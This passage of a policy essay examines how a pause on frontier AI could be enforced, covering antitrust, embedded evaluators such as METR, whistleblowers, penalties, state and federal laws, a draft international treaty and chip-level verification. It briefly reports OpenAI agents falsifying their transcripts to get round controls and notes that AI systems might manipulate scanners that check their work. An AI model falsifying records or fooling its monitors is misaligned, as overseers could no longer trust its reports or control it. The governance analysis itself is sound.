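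Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". They argue that developers can hold properly structured safety talks without one until Washington provides real leadership. The Trump administration's term "moat-digging" implies that the companies want to keep competitors out. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation while seeking exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. A company could sincerely want both, because an exemption might cover the years before Congress passes a safety law. But Zephyr Teachout, in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), argues that the industry's requests for an exemption, its own regulator and federal pre-emption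 of state laws would each free it from existing law.

Most antitrust specialists seem to agree that Congress should not grant an antitrust exemption. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of experts from across the political spectrum, the most common answer was that an exemption was unnecessary but that agency guidance would help. One respondent warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Evan Miller of the law firm Vinson & Elkins argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

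One existing tool is the business review letter, which ProMarket recommends for vetting coalitions of AI companies. The companies describe their plan to the Justice Department, which tells them whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. A favourable letter would reassure them about the federal government but would not stop a state or a private company from suing.

Hanley and Rao are therefore probably right about safety talks, shared tests and ordinary standards. But a letter cannot legalise an explicit agreement to train less, because such an agreement is illegal per se. Congress could better solve that problem by setting the limit itself. Felstead notes that companies obeying a statute are not conspiring, and a statute would also bind a company that refused to sign an agreement.

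### Can a company choose its own inspectors?

However the companies slow down, each will want proof that the others have too. On October 15 Anthropic announced that a team from METR had started work as embedded evaluators and would publish its assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Six METR employees have desks, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

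Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Karpf thinks the comparison fails because bank supervisors are there by law and are backed by the threat of severe fines. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who has the same skills and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for one, so evaluators will either be hoping for a job at the company or be less skilled than its staff.

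Karpf draws a comparison with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. The case supports his worry about money, since Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. It is weaker evidence that a legal requirement is enough, because US law already required Enron to have an outside auditor. The weakness was that Enron paid the auditor and could replace it.

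In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) applies the same argument to METR. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. It refuses cash from the companies but accepts free use of their models, which can be worth a great deal. It has also received $10 million through a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, funded that programme. Gyges suspects that the grant was meant for METR all along but admits to having no proof.

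The objections that METR is too small and lacks authority apply even if everyone involved has good motives. METR has about 35 employees, and six of them now work inside Anthropic. Placing six at each of five companies would take 30. METR can publish its conclusions, but Gyges points out that Anthropic can end its access at any time.

METR's first reports from this arrangement, published on November 5, provide some evidence on both sides. Anthropic had concluded that its models as of July 15 posed little catastrophic risk from automated AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees, but adds that the models may already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold, which an evaluator afraid of losing its access might have left out.

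METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to list what was missing, but outsiders cannot check how it reached those conclusions. A competitor deciding whether to stay slowed down would have to rely on METR's judgment.

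Some secrecy is unavoidable, and it helps with antitrust law, because competitors who showed each other their training plans would invite suspicion of collusion. An evaluator can see one company's secrets and tell the others only whether that company has kept to the agreement. This works only if all the companies trust the evaluator, which is a good reason not to let the inspected company choose the evaluator.

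Karpf and Amodei disagree less than their essays suggest. Karpf accuses Amodei of trusting the industry to regulate itself, but the September essay calls for governments to require evaluators at every frontier company, and the November outline would write them into law. A statute could stop Anthropic from sending METR away and give the evaluators a right to see particular records. It would still have to specify who hires and pays them and what they can do about a violation. Bank supervisors have all the legal backing Karpf wants, yet 31 of their findings against Silicon Valley Bank were still unresolved when it failed in March 2023.

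## How would a government detect and punish violations at home?

Even with inspectors in place, officials enforcing a pause have to learn that a prohibited training run is under way, get the evidence, prove the breach, stop the run and impose a penalty. Suppose they have a 60% chance of learning about a run, then a 90% chance of getting the evidence, a 70% chance of proving the breach and an 80% chance of enforcing a penalty. The chance that a violator is penalized is the product of the four, or about 30%.

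### Learning about a run

A cloud company has records of who rented its chips, how many and for how long. Chip makers know their customers, and electricity companies know which buildings draw unusual amounts of power. But these records don't show what the chips computed, and a developer that owns its data centres keeps many of the records itself.

In October 2023, US President Biden ordered developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A pause law could restore that duty and require cloud companies to report separately, so that officials could compare the two sets of reports.

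Incident reports are less useful for finding secret runs, because a run that goes smoothly produces no incident. Employees are a better source. If 50 people know about a prohibited run and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. If AI systems do most of the work and only ten people know, the chance falls to about 18%. Recursive self-improvement would therefore make violations harder to detect as well as more dangerous.

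California's SB 53 protects some of these people. According to the law firm ZwillGen, developers may not stop covered employees from reporting what the employees have reasonable cause to believe is a danger to public health or safety, or a breach of the law. Covered employees are those whose jobs include assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who keeps the chips running may not qualify. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill's protection, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. An employee who sues under these provisions can win only an injunction and lawyers' fees, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025).

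California's general whistleblower law covers any employee who reports a suspected breach of a statute. It would protect more people under a pause, because unauthorised training would itself be a breach.

A government could also pay people to report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects in large cases. The same share of a $1 million fine would be at most $300,000, less than a year's pay in the entry-level jobs that Anthropic advertises. Fines would have to be much larger for a share of them to be an effective reward.

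### Getting access and proving the breach

In the United States, a company can usually require inspectors to get a warrant. The Supreme Court held in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that even routine workplace safety inspections require one, though a judge may approve a visit under a neutral inspection plan without evidence of a violation. Inspectors can skip the warrant in a few closely regulated industries, but in *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the court said it had recognised only four, including mining and firearms dealing. Frontier AI probably would not qualify, since it has almost no history of regulation. Congress could make consent to inspections a condition of a licence, but officials would still need a warrant to inspect an unlicensed company such as Aldmoor.

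A company can delete digital records in minutes, so a statute could require developers to send copies of their training logs to an outside custodian as they create them. The custodian's copy would also have to be inaccessible to the models, since OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their transcripts in July.

A violation is harder to prove when a training run is close to the legal limit. Suppose inspectors establish that a company ran 10,000 chips for 40 days, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, but cannot tell what share of that speed the chips achieved. At 20% the run took about 7 × 10^24 operations, and at 50% about 1.7 × 10^25. If the limit is 10^25, a civil court might decide that a breach was more likely than not, but a criminal jury should acquit because it has to be sure beyond a reasonable doubt. In civil cases, the statute could require courts to presume that a run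 exceeded the limit unless the company produced complete logs.

### What current laws allow

California's governor signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). New York's RAISE Act followed that December, and that state's governor signed its final version on March 27, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the final version gives New York's Department of Financial Services broad powers to write and enforce rules. The European Commission enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office.

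| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Access to models and records | No special inspection power | Depends partly on rules still to come | The Commission can demand documents and test models, including their source code |
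| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

None of these laws bans companies from training a model, however large. Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined for failing to publish required documents or report incidents, for making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or for breaking its own safety framework. Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, according to Counsel Stack's *California Statutes*. New York's RAISE Act also gives private citizens no right to sue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

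Both states started with tougher proposals. California's legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York's original maximums were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) reports that New York's new office can raise money by charging large developers fees, and that courts can issue injunctions as well as fines.

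The EU has the strongest powers of the three. The Commission can order a company to reduce a model's risks, restrict its availability or withdraw it, and can fine a company that refuses access. But the Act mainly covers models placed on the EU market, so these powers may not extend to a research model that a company keeps in California.

Neither California nor the Commission appears to have fined a developer under these rules so far. Annual reports that California's emergency services office and Attorney General must publish from January 1, 2027 should provide some information about the state. The office's report will combine and anonymise incidents, so readers may not learn which companies had them.

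### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face breach?

Probably not, on the reading in Institute for Law & AI's *How Should AI Companies Approach Internal Use Reporting Under SB 53?*, a guide for engineers and researchers who work at AI developers. SB 53 makes developers report "critical safety incidents", and the bar is high. Depending on the type of incident, it must have:

- killed or injured someone
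- turned a catastrophic risk into actual harm, meaning more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage
- or, at a minimum, materially increased the risk of such a catastrophe

The breach hurt nobody and did little economic damage, so only the last of these could apply. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception. The falsified transcripts are some evidence of deception, and ExploitGym was designed to test hacking rather than deception of OpenAI. But California would also have to show that the agents' conduct demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI could reply that it had left out the controls it uses in ChatGPT. The Institute for Law & AI is probably right, though a court could disagree.

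The state would not have learned much from a mandatory report anyway. The report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally, and it can leave out logs. OpenAI's security alert came on July 19, so a 15-day deadline would have fallen in early August. On July 21, OpenAI had already published more than the report requires.

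California may also learn little from the summaries of internal-use risk that large developers send it, normally every three months. The statute sets no minimum level of detail, and legislators removed an earlier requirement to publish the assessments. The institute therefore suggests that employees press their companies to promise more in their safety frameworks, including reports of near misses. Such a promise would be binding until the company changed the framework. For a pause, making near-miss reports compulsory would be simpler, because reports required only after 50 casualties would come too late to help prevent the first disaster.

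### Stopping a run

A fine for a past violation does not shut down chips that are still running. To do that, officials need an injunction or the power to order a halt themselves. They may also want the model's weights destroyed. US consumer law offers some precedent. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, delete face-recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. Deletion takes away the model a company broke the law to build, but its staff keep what they learned and inspectors can't easily rule out a hidden copy.

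The US government has already used an existing power, export controls, to take frontier models out of service. In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed them on Anthropic's newly released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon told officials about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic shut off access to both models, Mike Masnick wrote on Techdirt. Export rules can restrict access by foreign nationals even inside the United States, so a company may find it hard to keep a service open only to Americans.

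This was much faster than a lawsuit. But export controls are an awkward way to enforce a pause on training, because a company can train a model without exporting it. The episode also shows why developers fear broad powers. The administration acted against one company's models without a published standard for when it would act against another's.

### When does breaking the rule pay?

A company that cares only about money will break the rule when

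gain from the violation > penalty × chance of paying it

S. 2938, the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, would fine companies at least $1 million a day. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), which is about $185 million a day. Revenue overstates what a company could gain by cheating, however. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, and most of its sales would continue even if it obeyed a pause.

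Suppose instead that a prohibited 60-day run would give a company a better model and $500 million of extra profit. Under SB 53, the expected fine for one violation is 30% of $1 million, or $300,000. A fine of $1 million a day would total $60 million, which would not deter the company even if it were certain to pay. If the company had a 30% chance of paying, the fine would have to be about $1.7 billion to deter it. If officials raised their chance of learning about a run from 60% to 90%, a fine of about $1.1 billion would be enough.

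A fine set as a percentage of turnover comes closer to deterring violations. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would take in $68 billion a year, and 3% of that is about $2 billion, enough to deter the violation in the example. But the EU uses turnover from the preceding financial year, and Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was only $1.4 billion. If its revenue for all of 2025 was four times that, the maximum fine in 2026 would be about $170 million. Fast-growing companies, which may have the most to gain from a new model, would face the smallest fines relative to their current size. A pause law could instead base the fine on the latest quarter's turnover or set it as a multiple of what the run cost.

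None of this deters Aldmoor, which has only $300 million to lose, or a company that expects to gain a permanent lead over its competitors, because no plausible fine would exceed the value of that lead. In both cases, officials have to catch the training run early enough to stop it.

### Would prosecutors seek prison or dissolution?

S. 5493, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, relies on prison terms and the forced closure of companies. These penalties deter executives more than a fine would, but only if executives expect prosecutors to seek them and courts to impose them.

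Past cases against large companies suggest that dissolution is unlikely. In 2002 a jury convicted Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, over the shredding of documents. The firm collapsed and tens of thousands of people lost their jobs, but the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005. Prosecutors have since often preferred settlements with big companies. In 2021 the Justice Department accused Boeing of deceiving regulators about the 737 MAX but agreed to defer the prosecution in return for about $2.5 billion, and in 2025 it agreed to drop the case. Closing a leading AI company would also hurt its customers.

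The threat of prison for individuals is more believable. Volkswagen designed software that made its diesel cars pass emissions tests they should have failed. In 2017 US courts sentenced one of its engineers to 40 months in prison and a manager to seven years. Both men had pleaded guilty, and the evidence showed that Volkswagen had hidden the scheme from regulators. A secret training run could leave similar evidence of concealment. But a jury might be reluctant to send an engineer to prison over a dispute about whether a model "could lead to" superintelligence, where there would be no such evidence.

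Research on ordinary crime has generally found that people respond more to the likelihood of getting caught than to the length of the sentence. Executives may weigh risks more carefully than most offenders, but a 20-year maximum that prosecutors never seek will probably deter them less than a two-year sentence they have seen a rival executive serve. Lawmakers could also add a penalty harsher than a fine but milder than dissolution, such as barring a company from training models for a year. Courts might be more willing to impose a ban than to dissolve the company because customers could keep using its existing models.

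### Washington and the states

A valid federal law overrides, or pre-empts, a state law that conflicts with it. The president alone cannot pre-empt state laws, so President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025 relies on indirect pressure. It provides for Justice Department lawsuits against state AI laws and for cuts in federal broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The lawsuits might fail, since the Supreme Court in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) upheld a California law on pork sales that mostly affected farmers in other states.

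Political pressure can stop a state bill without a lawsuit. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a frontier AI bill in 2026. The bill died in the state Senate after the administration sent a letter calling it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then unseated a state senator. Governors of both parties, including Ron DeSantis in Florida and Gavin Newsom in California, have opposed pre-emption, according to the National Law Review.

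States are poorly placed to run a pause, because a developer can train its models in another state. But theirs are the only US laws written specifically for frontier AI safety, so a federal law that displaced them without replacing them would leave less to enforce. The main federal proposals differ in what they would displace:

- Senator Blackburn's bill would override state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, but not general law such as negligence.
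- Obernolte and Trahan's draft of June 2026 would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The ban would last three years, and a safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports.
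- The FRONTIER Act, which the same two members introduced in July, would override laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, and would require outside evaluators to meet licensing standards.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

In June 2026 Anthropic told Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, as Sunil (2026) reported in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*. On October 16 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers, and many safety advocates thought the bill was not rigorous enough.

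Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would need a federal court order to block a dangerous model. It could get one only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not mention the harm of leaving the model available.

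The draft would override the same state laws as the FRONTIER Act and would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. On this reading, it could have blocked much of what the San Francisco nonprofits and Florida are asking for. Outside evaluators would certify themselves, and Commerce could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. Hashim found parts of the draft better than the FRONTIER Act, including its rules on company security and on models that escape containment.

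There is a reasonable argument for having a judge make these decisions. The administration restricted two of Anthropic's models in June, and a court can protect a company from officials who act out of spite. But holding a hearing before any order takes time that officials may not have, and judges know less about AI than evaluators do. A law could let officials suspend a model for a week or two while a court reviews the order.

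Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the company had shared the draft with a small number of congressional offices and that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Cimino conceded the pre-emption wording was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic promised to revise it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that a company that circulates a bill is showing lawmakers what it would accept.

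EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that on December 7 Dario Amodei said some congressional offices had asked for the text, the team had gone beyond its task, and he had not read the document himself. He acknowledged mistakes in the process. The draft is hard to reconcile with the speed limits on AI research that he proposed in November. A company could break a speed limit for months before its models put anyone in imminent danger, and Commerce would have no grounds under the draft to stop it until then.

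## How could countries check each other's compliance?

Even a government that enforces a pause perfectly at home controls only its own territory. As Nora Belrose warned in 2023, companies can rent chips abroad and researchers can move there. A finished model is even easier to move. At two bytes per weight, a model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A rival government can also announce a pause and continue development in secret.

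*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) estimates that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China paused too but nobody enforced the rule elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The paper therefore includes a draft treaty meant to cover every country.

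### The draft treaty

The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that ability. The treaty presumes that any unauthorised development above its training limits aims at superintelligence, so inspectors would only need to prove the size of the training run.

| Operations used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval or monitoring |
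| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Report in advance, get approval, accept monitoring |
| More than 10^24 | Prohibited |
| More than 10^23 in further training of an existing model | Prohibited |

These limits are very low. The ceiling of 10^24 is about a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute, and a run of that size costs about $1.4 million at the rental price used earlier. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody can predict how much training makes a model dangerous, and because they wanted to leave room for better training methods.

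In the middle band, a developer would submit its code, its data and an estimate of the computation. It could use only techniques on an approved list, and it would need written permission from US and Chinese inspectors at the site. An American start-up planning a $20,000 training run would therefore need a Chinese inspector's written permission. The treaty's technical staff could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

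Within 120 days, each country would have to put every cluster of AI chips larger than 16 Nvidia H100s, or the equivalent, into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models. Governments would update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory through installation at a declared site. If inspectors could not determine what a facility's chips were doing, the chips would have to be switched off.

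The draft would also restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose models, on spreading training across many small sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues expect that without these restrictions, the size of cluster that inspectors must find would shrink by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall below two within two years, and some individuals own two chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

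An Executive Council, which at first would include only the United States and China, would make the main decisions by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would run the inspections and maintain the detailed rules. Its director could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

Under the draft, a country that suspected a secret site could ask for a challenge inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 of these inspections a year. But the Council must approve each one by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto inspections of themselves. The draft models this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives countries no right to refuse an inspection, though Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that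 no country has ever requested a challenge inspection under the convention.

The draft makes up for some of this by letting the two powers rely on their own intelligence agencies. The Technical Body would have to pass them everything it learned, and neither country could interfere with the other's satellites. A veto would also look suspicious, though that would be much weaker evidence than a visit could provide.

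### A staged start

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and they sketch six stages by which countries might reach one. The first is a joint US–Chinese declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. In the second, the two governments would set up secure lines between their AI officials, exchange confidential annual reports and announce large training runs in advance. They would then negotiate the limits and test the inspections on each other.

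The treaty would take effect only in the fourth stage. The last two stages are for solving the safety problems and then, if that works, building superintelligence. The halt could last decades. This slow start makes the later stages harder, because more chips spread around the world every year.

The draft concentrates on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence just by running. That assumption already looks out of date. Scher and colleagues wrote that once a model could substantially automate AI research, the rules would also have to cover its use, which requires more intrusive monitoring. METR's estimate that AI has sped up Anthropic's progress suggests that this point has arrived or is close. A treaty signed in 2027 would probably need inspectors to check what models are working on as well as whether anyone is training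 new ones.

### Finding the chips

A government's ability to hide a cluster depends mostly on the cluster's size. The training times below come from the draft, which assumes each chip performs about 10^15 useful operations a second. This is faster than in the earlier examples because the draft assumes less precise arithmetic.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10^24 operations | When the draft expects registration | Can other countries find it? |
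|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Day 1 | Yes, it is hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Probably |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Very difficult |

The registration dates conflict with the treaty text, which gives countries 120 days to declare every cluster above 16 chips. Under the draft's timetable, the smallest clusters would stay unregistered for more than a year after that deadline.

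A cluster of 1,000 chips is the most worrying case in the table because it may escape detection, yet could exceed the treaty's main limit in under two weeks. It would take about four months to exceed a limit of 10^25 and more than three years to exceed one of 10^26.

Countries can detect each other's large data centers by their electricity use. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, and the transmission lines and waste heat are visible in satellite images. A thousand chips need only 0.7 megawatts, about as much as many ordinary factories use. To find smaller clusters, governments would depend more on sales records, interviews, informants and police work against black markets.

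*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each may be able to share one training run, so a country could avoid building anything conspicuous. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras at declared sites immediately. Eventually, they could verify a chip's location from how quickly it answers signals from servers around the world. Each chip would sign its answers with a secret digital key, but anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

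### Smuggling and the Nvidia hearing

Tracking has to begin with chips that have already gone missing. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s had been smuggled into China by late 2025. Even 1% of the low estimate would be enough for the 1,000-chip cluster in the table.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that computers containing the company's chips were being smuggled. Huang had not previously acknowledged that advanced Nvidia chips were reaching China this way, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He said Nvidia had obeyed US export controls and had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them.

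Part of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer to which Nvidia stopped selling in June 2025. Huang explained that during inspections of Megaspeed's data centres, "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He said he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of misleading investors and the public about diversion.

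Whoever is right, Nvidia formed only an impression of what was there, even though it made the chips, knew the buyer and got inside the buildings. Its main sanction was to stop selling. A treaty inspector would need the right to open every box and compare serial numbers with the factory's records.

Huang also described Fleet Intelligence, a new Nvidia technology that helps locate its chips. Such tools will probably be better at catching smugglers than at catching governments. Scher and colleagues warn that owners can decline to install tracking updates, and that a determined state could probably defeat the security of current chips.

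Even perfect location data would not show how chips are being used. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, complained of reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Those chips may be exactly where they are recorded as being. Export controls mainly govern who gets chips, but a pause has to govern what the chips compute, whoever is using them.

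Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that the Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.

### Checking what known chips are doing

There is a good deal of optimism about checking compliance at facilities that governments know about. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published in the legal journal Just Security, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that rules can constrain frontier development and deployment in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. The technical surveys broadly agree that this is possible, but much of the equipment needed does not exist yet.

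*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on 18 expert interviews and describes six "layers" of verification for large projects, meaning those that run thousands of chips for several months.

| Layer | What it can establish | How intrusive is it? | Is it ready? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Which program, model and data a chip used | Very, unless the chip keeps the details encrypted | No, and insecure chips may need replacing |
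| Taps on the cables between chips | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | Very, unless a sealed device does the analysis | No, but some versions could fit existing chips |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Slightly, but checking the declarations requires code and data | No |
| Whistleblowers | Hidden sites and false declarations | Slightly | Yes |
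| Interviews with staff | Contradictions in the official account | Moderately, and open to abuse | Largely |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites, purchases and secret programmes | Very, and without consent | Yes, but other countries may not trust the findings |

The sensors are part of a method called compute accounting. The operator declares every job its chips ran, and inspectors check that those jobs are real and add up to the chips' total computation. Inspectors can do this by picking short stretches of a job at random and running them again. If 1% of the stretches are false, re-running 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false stretch. This must happen on computers that both countries trust, since the code and data are valuable secrets. Neither country currently has such a facility to offer.

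The accounts also have to be very complete. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s and inspectors can explain 95% of what they did in a 30-day month. The other 5% is 360,000 chip-hours, enough for about 1.3 × 10^24 operations at the chip speed the draft treaty uses, which is over the treaty's limit. Inspectors would have to explain more than 96% of the work at this one site, and unexplained hours could also build up over several months or sites. With a limit of 10^25, explaining a little over 60% of the month's work would be enough.

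A cruder method is to slow the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas a chatbot's answers are only text. Scher and Thiergart suggest, for example, letting 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with everything else. The group could still serve customers but not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code, so this is one of the less intrusive options. But it would not reveal whether the chatbot was doing forbidden research.

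Time is the main obstacle. Scher and Thiergart think most of the methods they survey need years of development. One exception is a tamper-proof processor that sits beside an AI chip and checks its computations. Engineers could probably design and test one in under two years, then attach it to existing chips. For secure features inside the chips, the draft treaty relies on an estimate of two to five years, with less secure versions possible within months. Until such methods are ready, inspectors would have to work on site.

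If a treaty lets countries release models that pass agreed tests, the inspecting country must know that the model it tests is the one the other country uses, and the owner must know that nobody will copy it. Some Nvidia chips can already run a program in a protected area that neither side can read. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current versions would stop a well-resourced government, and a protected area would not make an unreliable safety test more reliable.

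Baker and colleagues believe that each layer, fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, so using several together would provide a margin for error. If three independent methods each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 87.5%. But a government that controls the building, the staff and the electricity supply may be able to defeat several methods at once, in which case the chance would be lower. Baker and colleagues also say that it will probably be possible to get round the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

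They also worry about too much verification. Monitoring equipment could leak trade secrets, and a device that can switch off another country's chips gives whoever controls it great power. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

### Why research is harder to monitor

Developing a better training method may take very little equipment. According to a study that Scher cites, researchers developed about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s provide. The draft treaty would not require anyone to declare a cluster that small. The experiments took around 10^21 operations or less, a tenth of the amount at which monitoring would begin. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster in the world.

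Checking compliance may be less hopeless than this sounds, for two reasons. First, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually want more chips to test its ideas at scale. Second, Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough for governments to keep in touch with many of them.

Criminal penalties would also discourage most researchers and nearly all investors. Scher guesses that a ban would cut the effort devoted to frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If progress fell in proportion, improvements that took a year before the ban would take between 10 and 100 years.

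That calculation assumes that people do the research. AI systems are easy to copy, do not resign in protest and would not be influenced by offers of asylum for researchers' families. Once they can do most of the work, a secret project needs a capable model and some chips but hardly any experts. Scher points out that monitoring AI systems raises fewer civil-liberties objections than monitoring people. However, inspectors can monitor these systems only on chips they know about.

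Scher lists 28 possible measures. Whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work look most useful against secret projects. Generous rewards for informants have a precedent, since the US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. At known companies, software could scan code and experiment records for forbidden work and show a human inspector only what it flagged. The scanner would have to resist manipulation, including by the AI systems whose work it was checking.

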